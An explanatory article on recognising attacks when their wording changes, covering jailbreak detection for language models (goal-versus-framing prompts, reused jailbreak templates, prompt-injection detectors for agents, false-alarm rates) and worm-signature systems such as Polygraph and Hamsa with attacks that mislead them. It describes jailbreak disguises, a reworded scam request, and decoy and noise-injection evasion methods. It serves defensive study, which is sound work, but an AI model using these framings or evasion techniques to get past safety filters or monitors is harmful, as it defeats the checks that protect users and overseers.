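# Recognising an attack or harmful request when its wording changes

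## What can stay fixed when the wording changes

Content-based detection examines the contents of an input, such as a network request or a message to a chatbot, to decide whether to let it through. Network engineers have used it for decades, and the companies that run large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now use it too. In both settings, an attacker who finds that one wording is detected can try another with almost no effort. Detection keeps working only if something in the attack stays the same when the wording changes.

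In a mild case, three people might ask for a scam message in requests that have hardly a word in common. One asks a chatbot outright for a scam text that looks like it came from a bank and gets people to reply with their card details. Another asks for a page of a novel in which a swindler writes a notice from a lender's security desk, with the notice printed in full. The third writes in Portuguese and asks for sample correspondence for a staff exercise, urgent in tone, that invites the customer to confirm the digits on the front of the plastic.

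A keyword filter that blocks "scam" and "card details" stops the blunt request and passes the other two. Adding "notice" and "customer" to the list would also block a lot of honest business mail. The filter already blocks a pensioner who asks how to recognise a scam text, because her question contains the word "scam". More elaborate filters also flag harmless requests. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) shows harmless requests that safety filters wrongly flagged alongside the harmful requests they resemble. On undisguised prompts, the filter LlamaGuard was right 95% of the time, while PromptGuard flagged nearly every harmless prompt in the test.

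An answer to any of the three requests gives the asker the same thing, a message in which somebody poses as a bank to get a stranger's card number.

### Necessary features and features that samples merely share

A *signature* is a rule that marks an input as malicious when it has stated features; a keyword list is a crude example. An *invariant feature* is one that all variants of an attack or request share, and it may be in the bytes, the text, the meaning or the inner workings of a model. A *necessary condition* is a feature the attack needs to succeed. A feature is *specific* when it is rare in harmless inputs. Much of this vocabulary comes from work on network worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and especially on *polymorphic* worms, which change their form at every use while doing the same thing. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song) defines a worm's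 invariant bytes as those "which if changed, cause an exploit no longer to function".

If every working attack has a feature F, a detector that flags every input with F misses no working attack. Its *false negative rate*, the share of malicious inputs it misses, is zero. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless inputs it flags, is the share of harmless inputs that have F. Being necessary for an attack doesn't limit how common F is among harmless inputs. For example, a request for a scam message must ask for a message, but so must a request for a birthday greeting, so a detector that flags every request for a message would flag both.

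If an attack needs both F₁ and F₂, a detector that requires both works better than one that requires only one of them. It still misses no attacks, and it flags only the harmless inputs that have both features. For example, a scam message needs a false sender and a demand for something of value. Charity appeals contain the demand and parodies contain the false sender, but few harmless texts contain both.

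In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues formally define two properties of a signature. Let $L$ be the set of all inputs that exploit a given flaw in a program. A signature is complete if it flags every member of $L$ (no false negatives) and sound if it flags nothing outside $L$ (no false positives). A signature that flags every input with a feature necessary for the exploit is complete. It is sound only if that feature is also sufficient for the exploit, which a single feature seldom is.

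$L$ contains all the inputs that would work, including those nobody has written yet, so a defender never has $L$, only a collection of captured attacks. Whatever those attacks all share is at best a candidate for $F$, because samples can also share features when one person wrote them or one script generated them. Given only two samples of a worm, Newsome and colleagues' system produced signatures so narrow that they missed every later copy.

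Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found a modern version of this in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. An agent here is a language model that calls tools such as mail or payment services, and an attacker hijacks it by planting instructions in text that a tool returns. The researchers trained a detector based on word statistics on AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of agent sessions. It reached an AUROC of 0.999 on other sessions from that collection, but only 0.520 on a different collection, AgentDojo. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The strongest single sign of harmlessness the detector had learned was the string "2026", which occurred in 74% of the benign training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones. Attackers surely don't have to avoid mentioning the year,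 so this difference came from how the data was generated. Removing all digits barely changed the score, which suggests that the data contained many other such traces.

Showing that an attack needs a feature takes an argument, or an experiment in which the attack fails once the feature is removed. For a flaw in a program, the argument can come from the code. For a request, it tends to come from the definition of the harm. For example, a text that doesn't ask anyone to deceive anyone is not a request for a scam. This argument is reasonable but a little fragile, because the feature is necessary only under that definition. A rule that checks for card numbers will miss a scam that asks the victim to call a fake helpline instead.

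### Goal, framing and template

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developers built safeguards to prevent. Kumari's November 2026 newspaper guide, *Explained*, lists the usual disguises: role-play, coded language, odd spellings, translation, and a series of innocent questions that gradually leads to the forbidden one. In most of these, the attacker changes how the request is presented but still asks for the same thing.

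The *goal* is what someone asks for, regardless of how they word it. The *framing* is the story, role or format around the goal. In the scam example, the goal stays the same, while the framing is a novel in one version and a staff exercise in another. The blunt version has no framing.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, treat every prompt as a composition of a goal and a framing, and they take their account of why framing works from psychology, where people are known to respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". Suppose the goal fixes a task $T$, with a list of rewards $r_T$ for doing it and a list of penalties $b_T$. The framing $F$ supplies weights $\omega(F)$ on these considerations. The model complies when

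$$\omega(F)^{\top}(r_T - b_T) > U,$$

where $U$ is a threshold it acquired in training. Change the framing and the weights change; the sum can then cross the threshold although the goal, and with it $r_T - b_T$, is exactly what it was. Farzam and colleagues posit this rule and do not claim to have measured it inside a model. It is also a simplification to treat the two parts as freely interchangeable, and they say as much: a fluent prompt needs a framing that suits its goal, and not every story can carry every request.

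The reverse is just as common. Someone finds a framing that works, and others reuse it for their own goals. A reused framing is called a *template*. *JailbreakLens* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes collections of jailbreak prompts that researchers had already split into questions and templates, with a placeholder in the template where the question goes. The paper sorts the templates' sentences into eight kinds, including ones that set a scene, describe a character, give rules, forbid certain replies or hold the placeholder.

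Their counts show that a feature can be common without being necessary. In the templates that tell the model to assume some responsibility, about half of the sentences describe the character the model is to play, usually one free of ethical limits. The few templates that ask the model to continue a piece of text have no such sentence. A detector that required one would do well on the popular templates but miss all the text-continuation ones.

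### Where a fixed feature might lie

A defender has several places to look.

- The bytes or words may contain a fixed string, if the system at the receiving end insists on one.
- The meaning of the goal may stay the same through every paraphrase and translation.
- The framing may recur, because attackers copy a template that works and change only the question.
- The model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text, may be similar for requests that look different on the page, and Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor such signals.
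- The answer may give the request away, since every successful version of the scam request ends in a scam message, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers examine responses as well as prompts.
- A pattern across many inputs may be visible when no single input looks suspicious, as when fifty new accounts all ask for bank notices within the hour.

How much the wording of an attack can change depends on the system that receives it. A server program parses requests by rigid rules, and a worm with a wrong protocol keyword may never reach the faulty code, so those exact bytes are necessary. A language model can interpret a request for a scam message in English or Portuguese, misspelt, in verse, or spread over ten polite questions. Its developers wanted this flexibility because honest users also phrase things in many ways. Newsome and colleagues use the term "wildcard bytes" for the parts of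 a worm that can take any value without breaking the attack, and nearly every word in a request to a language model is similarly replaceable.

For language models, then, the necessary feature F usually has to be a feature of the text's meaning, which is harder to detect reliably. A program can check exactly whether an input contains a given string of bytes, but a classifier that judges whether a text asks for a fraudulent message will make mistakes. The guarantee that the detector misses nothing holds only if the classifier recognises F every time. If it recognises F in only 90% of the inputs that have it, the detector misses a tenth of the attacks, even though every attack has F. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that use signals from inside the model on twelve families of published jailbreaks, and no design covered all the families evenly.

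### When attacks are rare

False alarms deserve at least as much attention as misses, because harmless inputs vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of the harmful inputs with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Among a million inputs, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless inputs, so it raises about ten false alarms for each true one.

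In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are harmful, TPR the share of harmful inputs the detector catches and FPR its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters.

| Harmful inputs | Caught | False positive rate | True alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Alarms that are right |
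|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). People commit the base-rate fallacy when they interpret a test without considering how rare the condition is. In his example, a test is 99% accurate for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. Studies of industrial control rooms also led him to suspect that operators lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms are false.

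Detectors from 2026 still have this problem. At an attack rate of 2%, far higher than in the calculation above, one of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.879. The usual kind of test would not have shown this. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

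For this reason *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports how many jailbreaks a detector catches at very low false positive rates, such as 0.1%. That standard is hard to meet. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, none of the four model-internal detectors tested by Tehabsim and colleagues caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families. (They worked with four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards.) The actual false positive rate can also exceed the one a detector was set for. When the team set one detector's threshold for 5% false positives on a tidy set of instructions and then ran it on prompts from real users, the actual rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

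Checking for a necessary feature misses no harmful inputs, but the detection rate has little effect on the share of alarms that are correct. A necessary feature can still be useful as a first filter. Suppose every harmful input has feature F, and so do 1% of harmless ones. In a million inputs, 100 of them harmful, discarding everything without F leaves all 100 harmful inputs and about 10,000 harmless ones. Harmful inputs are then about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the 95% detector still flags 0.1% of the harmless inputs that remain, it raises about 10 false alarms and 95 true ones, so about nine in ten alarms are correct.

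That assumption may not hold, because the harmless inputs that pass the sieve resemble attacks, and a detector may well wrongly flag them more often than average. The detector with the 12.2 false alerts flagged 11.8% of plainly benign sessions but 38.7% of the harmless sessions in the collection's "hard negative" class, about three times the rate. If the same ratio held here, the sieve and the detector together would raise about 33 false alarms and 95 true ones, so roughly three in four alarms would be correct.

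## Byte patterns that every working exploit must contain

A worm spreads by sending a server an exploit, an input that triggers a flaw in the server's software and lets the worm's code take control of the machine. Worms are the clearest case of a necessary feature because an analyst with the server's source code can work out which inputs reach the flaw. The first automatic generators of worm signatures looked for whatever the captured samples happened to share, rather than analysing the flaw.

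In the early 2000s, network operators filtered worms by searching traffic for signatures, which were known byte strings (runs of consecutive bytes). Experts wrote these signatures by hand, hours or days after an outbreak began. Researchers set out to automate the work because this was too slow. The Slammer worm, for example, infected its vulnerable population in under ten minutes. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) cites simulations in which a signature had to be ready within 60 minutes to contain a worm as slow as Code Red, and in well under five minutes for one like Slammer.

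### One long shared string

*Honeycomb* (Kreibich and Crowcroft, 2003) was the earliest of three such systems. It runs on a honeypot, a decoy machine that no honest user has a reason to contact, so any traffic it receives is suspect. Honeycomb compares the messages from two connections to the same service and extracts the longest byte string that both contain. In a 24-hour run on a home cable connection, it produced 25 signatures with such strings. These averaged 136 bytes and included precise signatures for the Slammer and CodeRed II worms.

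*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) monitors the traffic entering a whole network. Worms of the time found victims by trying addresses at random, so Autograph treats a sender as suspect once it has tried to reach several machines that don't answer. It splits each suspect flow (everything one side sends over a connection) into blocks and counts how many flows contain each block. It then adopts the most frequent blocks as signatures until they cover a chosen share of the suspect flows. On one day of web traffic from a research institute in Berkeley, the signatures caught every worm and flagged nothing harmless when that share was between 90% and 94.8%. About 5% of the suspect flows were harmless, so a higher share forced the system to create signatures for them too. Kim and Karp expected the right share to differ from site to site.

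EarlyBird, the system of Singh and colleagues, searches all traffic, not just traffic from a list of suspect senders. It looks for strings that appear often and that many different machines send to many others. On a university network, it extracted signatures for the Blaster, MyDoom and Kibuv.B worms before anyone had publicly disclosed them.

All three systems need a worm to carry one fixed string that is long enough to be rare elsewhere. This was a fair assumption in 2004, when Singh and colleagues knew of no worm without some constant part, and most were identical in every copy. But a worm's author can encrypt the program under a new key for each victim and add a short decryption routine, written differently each time, that unpacks it on arrival. Free software for doing this already existed. The only constant parts may then be a few scattered bytes, and Kim and Karp warned that a shared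 string of about four bytes is too short to be a safe signature. Autograph did find a signature for their artificial polymorphic version of CodeRed II, but they had left a 56-byte sequence unchanged in every copy.

### What a polymorphic worm has to keep

Newsome and colleagues based their system, Polygraph, on a difference between worms and viruses. A virus is a program stored on the victim's machine, and its author can disguise every byte of it as long as it still runs. A worm first has to get in through a flaw in somebody else's software, and its author can't disguise the bytes needed to exploit that flaw.

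A worm contains three kinds of bytes. Invariant bytes are those the exploit needs, wildcard bytes can have any value, and code bytes make up the worm's program and decryption routine. The code bytes change from copy to copy, though how thoroughly depends on how well the worm is disguised.

Invariant bytes have two main sources. The first is protocol framing, the keywords and markers that identify the type of request to the server. The program reaches the flawed code only if the request passes a series of checks, so an exploit must contain whatever passes them. The second is the overwrite value. Many exploits overwrite a memory address that tells the program which instruction to run next. The new address has to lead to the worm's code, or to a suitable instruction in a library already on the machine, and few addresses do. CodeRed used an instruction in a common Windows library, and only six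 addresses would have worked across the first two releases of Windows 2000.

The main example is a flaw in Apache, a widely used web server. A web request normally has one line labelled "Host:", which names the site the visitor wants. When a request had two, Apache joined their contents in a stretch of memory that could be too small for both, and any excess overwrote a return address. An exploit for this flaw must contain "GET", "HTTP/1.1", "Host:" twice, and the replacement address in the second Host line. The rest can vary, including the page requested, any additional header lines, the filler and the encrypted program. If the worm can place its code anywhere within a 64-kilobyte region of memory, only the first two bytes of the address stay the same.

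Newsome and colleagues surveyed more than fifteen flaws across various operating systems and applications, and found that nearly all of them require any exploit to contain some invariant content. They claim this only for a significant fraction of all flaws, not for every one. The amount of invariant content varies a lot. For the flaw that the Lion worm used in BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses, only a single bit of the message's header has to be right, plus a three-byte marker near the end and the overwritten address. The ADMworm has no fixed framing, just an overwrite value.

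Their evidence that these bytes are necessary varies in strength. Where they had the server's source code, they could check which requests reach the flaw, which is the kind of evidence needed to show necessity. Where they didn't, they studied how existing exploits worked, which can't rule out an exploit that nobody has written yet. In *Hamsa* (2006), a successor to Polygraph, Li, Sanghi and colleagues concede that a worm with no invariant bytes is possible and would evade every system that looks at content, though they thought such worms unlikely in practice.

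Each invariant string makes a poor signature on its own. Ordinary web requests also contain "GET" and "HTTP/1.1". The address is rarer, but a string of two to four bytes can easily appear by chance in an uploaded picture. Newsome and colleagues found address bytes from real worms in harmless requests to their own laboratory, so they looked for signatures made of several short strings.

### From captured samples to a signature

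Polygraph starts from two pools of flows sent to the same service. The suspicious pool holds flows that another detector has flagged, and the innocuous pool holds traffic that seems harmless. The detector flags some harmless flows by mistake, and these are called noise.

Polygraph first lists every byte string of at least two bytes that occurs in at least three suspicious flows. It leaves out fragments of longer strings, so if "HTTP" is on the list, "TTP" gets its own entry only if it also occurs in three flows outside "HTTP". Keeping only these strings removes nearly all of the random filler and encrypted code and reduces each flow to a short sequence of shared strings. Polygraph can turn these sequences into three types of signature.

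The simplest signature is the conjunction, which is the set of all strings that appear in every suspicious flow. It matches a new flow that contains all of these strings, in any order.

An ordered signature (the paper's term is "token subsequence") also requires the strings to appear in a fixed sequence. To find one, Polygraph aligns two samples so that matching characters line up, and then has to choose among many possible alignments. Simply taking the alignment with the most matching characters would be a mistake, as an example from the paper shows. Take the strings "oxnxexzxtwox" and "ytwoyoynyeyz". Both contain the letters o, n, e, z in that order, with other characters in between. Both also contain the unbroken word "two". The first alignment matches four characters and the second only three, but scattered letters are weak evidence that two texts have anything to do with each other.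 Polygraph therefore charges a penalty of 0.8 for each gap between matched pieces:

$$\text{score} = \text{matching characters} - 0.8 \times \text{gaps}.$$

Gaps before the first match and after the last carry no penalty. The scattered letters have three gaps between them and score 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6. The word "two" has no gaps, so it scores higher, at 3.

The probabilities support this choice. In random bytes, a given letter turns up about once in 256 positions, so a text of 1,000 bytes has a roughly even chance of containing all four letters in order (54.8%, by the paper's calculation). The three letters of "two" in direct succession have only about a 0.006% chance of appearing. (The paper prints 0.0000595% here, which is the correct fraction with a percent sign added by mistake.)

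With more than two samples, Polygraph aligns the first two, then aligns the result with the third, and so on. A poor early alignment can't be undone later. To make one less likely, before aligning anything the system discards everything except the strings that all the samples contain.

The third type, the Bayes signature, gives each string a score instead of requiring all of them. If a string occurs in a share $t$ of the suspicious flows and a share $s$ of harmless ones, its score depends on

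$$\log\frac{t}{s}.$$

A string scores zero if it is equally common in worms and innocuous traffic, and high if it is common in worms and rare elsewhere. Polygraph adds up the scores of the strings in a flow and flags the flow if the total exceeds a threshold, which it sets by trying the signature on the innocuous pool. This treats the strings as independent. "GET" and "HTTP/1.1" plainly are not, but the error does little harm because both score close to zero. The advantage of scoring is that a worm copy that lacks one of the strings can still exceed the threshold.

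So far this assumes that the suspicious pool contains only copies of one worm. If it contains two different worms, or noise, the flows may not all share a useful string. For conjunctions and ordered signatures, Polygraph handles this with hierarchical clustering. Each flow starts as its own cluster, with a signature that matches only itself. For every pair of clusters, the system works out the signature they would have if merged and measures how often it matches the innocuous pool. It then merges the pair whose joint signature matches least often. Two copies of the same worm share the whole combination of invariant strings, which is rare in harmless traffic. A worm and a harmless request tend to share only common strings such as "GET", so their joint signature would produce many false positives. The merging stops when every remaining merger would push the false positive rate too high. Clusters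 with fewer than three flows produce no signature.

### How well the signatures worked

Newsome and colleagues had no polymorphic worm to test on, so they made their own from three real exploits, two against web servers (Apache and the smaller ATPhttpd) and one against BIND. They assumed the best possible disguise, so they filled all wildcard and code bytes with random values. For web traffic, they trained Polygraph on five days of requests recorded at the edge of their laboratory's network (45,111 flows) and measured false positives on ten days of later traffic (125,301 flows). For BIND, they used a day's traffic from a busy server, 500,000 flows for training and a million for testing. They ran each experiment five times and reported the second-worst result.

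Every signature in the table detected all copies of its worm, so the signatures differed only in false alarms. The flow counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Signature | Apache: false positive rate | Harmless flows flagged, of 125,301 | BIND: false positive rate | Harmless flows flagged, of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% | about 115,900 | 0.3279% | about 3,279 |
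| Best single string | 0.008% | about 10 | 0.0023% | about 23 |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% | about 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Ordered | 0.0008% | about 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Bayes | 0.008% | about 10 | 0.0023% | about 23 |

The first row shows the older approach of matching one long string. The longest string that all copies of the Apache worm share is "HTTP/1.1" followed by a line break, and blocking every request that contains it would block nearly all requests to the web server.

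The best single string did far better, but Newsome and colleagues found it by trying every string and picking the one with the fewest false positives, which a system facing a new worm couldn't do. For both worms, it was the same two bytes of the overwritten address. It raised only ten false alarms in ten days, but the laboratory was a small site with about 12,500 requests a day. At a site with a thousand times the traffic, this signature would block about a thousand legitimate requests a day, and the ordered signature about a hundred.

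The full conjunction removed seven of the ten false alarms that the address bytes alone produced, which is a little surprising because the other strings it requires are mostly ones that nearly every web request contains. If 92.5% of harmless requests contain "HTTP/1.1", whether or not they contain the address bytes, requiring that string as well would remove only about one of the ten. The harmless requests with those two bytes were probably not typical. Uploads are the requests most likely to contain arbitrary binary data, and they normally begin with "POST", not "GET". A string that is useless as a signature can therefore still be useful as part of one, if it tends to be missing from the harmless inputs that contain the rarer string. In the BIND test, the address bytes alone matched about 23 harmless flows and the three-byte marker about 3,279, but not one flow in a million had both.

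The numbers in the bottom half of the table are small, so the differences between them deserve some caution. Any flow that matches the ordered signature must also match the conjunction, so the ordered signature can't produce more false alarms than the conjunction. But the estimate of how much better it is depends on two flows. Zero matches in a million flows is also compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million.

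The Bayes signature did no better than the best single string because it effectively relied on that string alone. For the Apache worm, the address bytes scored 3.15 and the threshold was 1.99. All the other strings together scored about 0.12, so only the address bytes determined whether the signature raised an alarm. For BIND, the address bytes scored 4.33 against a threshold of 4.22. If the threshold had been slightly above 4.33, the signature would have required both strings, making it equivalent to the conjunction. Newsome and colleagues suspect that a stricter limit on false positives in training would have had this effect.

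The perfect detection of worm copies is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built the test worms by holding fixed the bytes they had judged invariant and randomising the others. The result shows that Polygraph can recover those bytes from samples. The only evidence that a real attacker would have to keep them is the analysis of the flaws.

Two samples of a worm were too few, but three gave the right signature every time, because accidental matches across three samples are rare. The Apache worm has about 900 wildcard bytes. By a rough calculation, two random sequences of that length share about a dozen two-byte strings by chance, and a signature that includes those strings will match almost no future copies. Three such sequences share only about 0.2 on average, and four share practically none. This depends on the wildcard bytes being random, and if they are more repetitive,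 three samples won't be enough.

Newsome and colleagues then added noise by mixing 5 copies of a worm with up to 50 harmless flows in the suspicious pool. With clustering, the conjunction and ordered signatures caught every copy even when noise made up 91% of the pool. The Bayes signature worked without clustering until noise exceeded 80%, then missed every copy. It failed because, to keep out accidental strings, the Bayes method considers only strings found in at least 20% of the suspicious pool, and 5 worm copies among more than 25 flows in total fall below that. A lower threshold would let the method tolerate more noise.

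False alarms also rose at these noise levels. With 50 harmless flows in the pool, the Bayes signature for the Apache worm consisted only of strings common in normal traffic, and it flagged about 10% of harmless requests. The clustering methods kept their good worm signature but also produced signatures for groups of similar harmless flows, as if these were further worms. The extra signatures flagged a little over 1% of harmless requests, about 1,500 flows in the test traffic, while the worm signature flagged only one to three flows. Newsome and colleagues blame the small size of their site, and think a more varied innocuous pool would have exposed the bad signatures. No extra signatures appeared in the BIND test, where the innocuous pool was more than ten times as large.

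Mixing copies of two different worms in one pool created no additional problems. The clustering methods produced a signature for each worm, and the Bayes method produced a single signature that matched both.

### Hamsa

Clustering is slow because the system has to build and test a signature for every pair of flows. On a desktop computer of the time, Polygraph could process 100 samples in under ten seconds without clustering, but 25 samples took up to ten minutes with clustering. This is too long for a worm like Slammer, and operators cannot count on having noise-free pools.

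Li and colleagues designed Hamsa to handle noise without clustering. Its signatures resemble Polygraph's conjunctions but also specify how often each string must occur, such as two Host lines. Finding the best such signature in a noisy pool is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. As a shortcut, Hamsa builds the signature one string at a time. Among the strings that keep the signature's false positive rate under a limit, it adds the one that leaves the signature matching the most suspicious flows. The limit gets stricter as the signature grows. In the tests, it started at 15% of harmless flows and was halved at every step. Hamsa then keeps the partial signature with the best balance between suspicious flows covered and harmless flows matched.

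For the basic form of this procedure, Li and colleagues prove a limit on how many worm copies in the pool the signature can miss. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the suspicious pool that really is worm traffic, and let $\sigma$ be the sum of the limits used at the successive steps. Then

$$\text{share of worm copies missed} \le \sigma\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

At every step, Hamsa could choose the worm's next true invariant string, which would lose no worm copies. It picks a different string only if that string matches at least as many suspicious flows. If the different string loses some worm copies, it must match enough noise to make up for them, but the limit at that step allows it to match only a small part of the noise. With five limits of 20%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, $\sigma$ is 0.35. The signature then misses at most 1.84% of the copies when 5% of the pool is noise, and at most 8.75% when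 20% is noise. At about 74% noise, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything, although Hamsa may still do well in practice.

The proof holds whatever the variable part of the worm contains, so it covers any disguise. It does assume that the combination of invariant strings is rare enough to stay under the limits, and that the noise resembles normal traffic.

Hamsa was 64 to 361 times faster than Polygraph in direct comparisons, with both systems written in the same programming language. An optimised version of Hamsa processed 500 samples with 20% noise in under six seconds, which would have met even the deadline for Slammer.

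Li and colleagues tested Hamsa, their system for generating worm signatures, on five kinds of artificial worm, using 5,000 new copies of each and 16 gigabytes of normal traffic. Its signatures missed none of the copies. For three worms made from real exploits (CodeRed II and the two web-server exploits from the Polygraph tests), they also raised no false alarms. The other two worms were made with CLET and TAPiON, publicly available tools for disguising code, and their signatures flagged 0.06% and 0.18% of harmless flows.

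Those two signatures, however, match remnants that the tool leaves in its output, which an attack doesn't need to exploit the server's flaw. Newsome and colleagues had already found strings common to all 100 disguised programs they generated with CLET, but after reading its source code they thought that its authors could easily remove many of them. With few samples, Hamsa's signatures for these tools also included strings that the samples shared by chance. One required the letters "ER", which came from English words that the tool used as padding, so it missed the 5% of copies without those letters. Li and colleagues recommend collecting about 100 samples of an unknown worm, far more than the three that were enough for Polygraph's random filler.

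They also tried a worm whose variable part contained strings copied from the noise in the pool. Polygraph's signature then missed every copy of the worm, while Hamsa still found the right signature. *LISABETH* (Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) later reported a different attack that defeated Hamsa.

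## How attackers mislead learned signatures, and signatures derived from the program

Polygraph and Hamsa learn to recognise a worm from copies that the worm's author wrote, and the author can fill the wildcard bytes with material chosen to confuse the learner. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song, who had introduced Polygraph a year earlier, examine how much damage this could do. They point out that most learning algorithms suit examples that come from nature or from a helpful teacher, whereas a worm's author is a malicious teacher. Some of the attacks they describe work even if every flow in the suspicious pool is a copy of the worm, so using a more accurate detector to fill the pool wouldn't stop them.

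### Decoys that the worm later drops

A decoy, which the papers call a red herring, is a byte string that a worm carries but doesn't need. Polygraph's conjunction signature requires every string that all the captured copies share, so if they all carry the same 400 decoys, the signature requires all 400. If the attacker then drops one decoy, the signature misses every new copy until the system captures one and removes the missing string from the signature. The attacker can then drop another, and can repeat this for 400 rounds.

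To do this, the author has to notice when a new signature comes out. A simpler version leaves the choice to chance. Each copy of the worm includes each of $\alpha$ decoys with probability $p$. After $s$ captured copies, the number of decoys that all of them happen to share is on average $\alpha p^s$, and the signature requires every one of these. A new copy contains them all with probability $p^{\alpha p^s}$, so the share of new copies that the signature misses is about

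$$F = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}.$$

With 400 decoys and $p$ = 0.995, the signature misses about 86% of new copies after 5 samples, 70% after 100 and 1% after 1,000. It improves far too slowly to stop a worm. Newsome and colleagues checked the formula on a real exploit against the ATPhttpd web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, enough for 400 two-byte decoys, and the measured rates closely matched the formula.

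They then estimated how many machines would be infected during the delay. In their model, a worm picks internet addresses at random, one million machines are vulnerable, and the defender monitors 1,000 addresses. The worm reaches vulnerable machines a thousand times as often as monitored addresses, so early in the outbreak it infects about 1,000 machines for each sample the defender captures. If the signatures catch nothing until $s$ samples have arrived, the worm will by then have infected roughly $1 - e^{-s/1000}$ of the vulnerable machines.

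Without decoys, five samples are enough for a correct signature, and the worm infects about 5,000 machines, or 0.5%. With 400 decoys dropped one by one, it infects 330,000. The random version infects nearly as many, 305,000 with $p$ = 0.999. These figures understate the infections, because the model assumes that every new signature reaches every machine instantly.

Polygraph's clustering coped well with accidental noise, but it doesn't help here. If it puts all the worm copies in one cluster, the signature is the same as without clustering. If it splits them, the copies in each smaller cluster share more decoys, so the signatures become even narrower.

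Hamsa resists decoys better because it stops adding strings once a signature matches few enough harmless flows. With the settings that made Polygraph miss 70% of new copies after 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5%. An attacker who can also add noise to the pool can still influence which decoys Hamsa chooses, then leave those decoys out of later copies. The bound that Li and colleagues proved for Hamsa doesn't cover these later copies, because it limits only how many copies in the pool the signature misses.

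### Scores that no threshold can separate

Leaving decoys out of later copies of a worm doesn't evade Polygraph's Bayes signature, which adds up the scores of the strings it finds. Decoys raise a copy's total, but they don't change the threshold, which Polygraph sets from harmless traffic, so a copy without them still scores above it.

Newsome and colleagues found an attack that raises the scores of harmless traffic. The attacker takes decoys from a type of request that honest users occasionally send, and puts only some of these decoys in each copy of the worm.

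Suppose 5% of harmless requests contain all ten of a certain set of strings, and the rest contain none. Each worm copy contains a random three of the ten, plus the bytes the exploit needs, which also appear in 1 in 10,000 harmless requests. Using base-10 logarithms, each of the ten strings scores log(0.30/0.05), or about 0.78, and the exploit bytes score log(1/0.0001) = 4. A worm copy therefore totals about 6.3, while a harmless request with all ten strings totals 7.8. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks 5% of harmless requests. Capturing more samples doesn't help, because the frequencies stay the same.

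The attacker can't see the defender's pool of harmless traffic and has to guess how common the borrowed strings are in it. The researchers calculated that a rough guess is enough for a wide range of values. The attacker can also remove most of the guesswork by adding invented strings to the pool, which only requires sending harmless requests that contain them. Polygraph's designers had planned to use old recordings of harmless traffic, made before anyone could have known of the flaw, so that the pool couldn't contain the worm. Old recordings can still contain the invented strings, because an attacker can send them before finding a flaw to exploit.

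The same method would work on spam filters that learn from word frequencies. If spammers pad their messages with the vocabulary of job offers, a filter that learns to block the spam may also start blocking real job offers. Newsome and colleagues add that a careful user might then hesitate to mark such messages as spam, which would leave the filter without training examples.

### Noise made to order

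Polygraph could find a worm in a pool that was mostly accidental noise. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues showed that much less noise can mislead Polygraph if an attacker designs the worm to produce it.

In their attack, each worm copy sends a companion flow to the same victim. The companion looks like the worm and carries a few random strings from that copy, but not the bytes the exploit needs. Polygraph's clustering merges the two flows whose shared strings are rarest in harmless traffic. The random strings a copy shares with its companion are likely to be rarer than the exploit bytes it shares with other copies, so the system tends to pair each copy with its own companion. The resulting signatures describe accidental features of single copies. To defeat the Bayes signature as well, the companions contain fragments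 of strings common in harmless traffic, which have much the same effect as the borrowed decoys.

Because Polygraph's software was not public, Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They counted an attack as successful if no conjunction or ordered signature matched the worm and the Bayes signature flagged more than 1% of harmless flows. They ran two series of tests, one of 45 runs and one of 20, with different borrowed strings. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack defeated each type of signature.

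| Signature defeated | One companion per copy, series 1 | One companion per copy, series 2 | Two companions per copy, series 1 | Two companions per copy, series 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 65% | 88.9% | 95% |
| Ordered | 60.0% | 40% | 73.3% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 20% | 62.2% | 85% |

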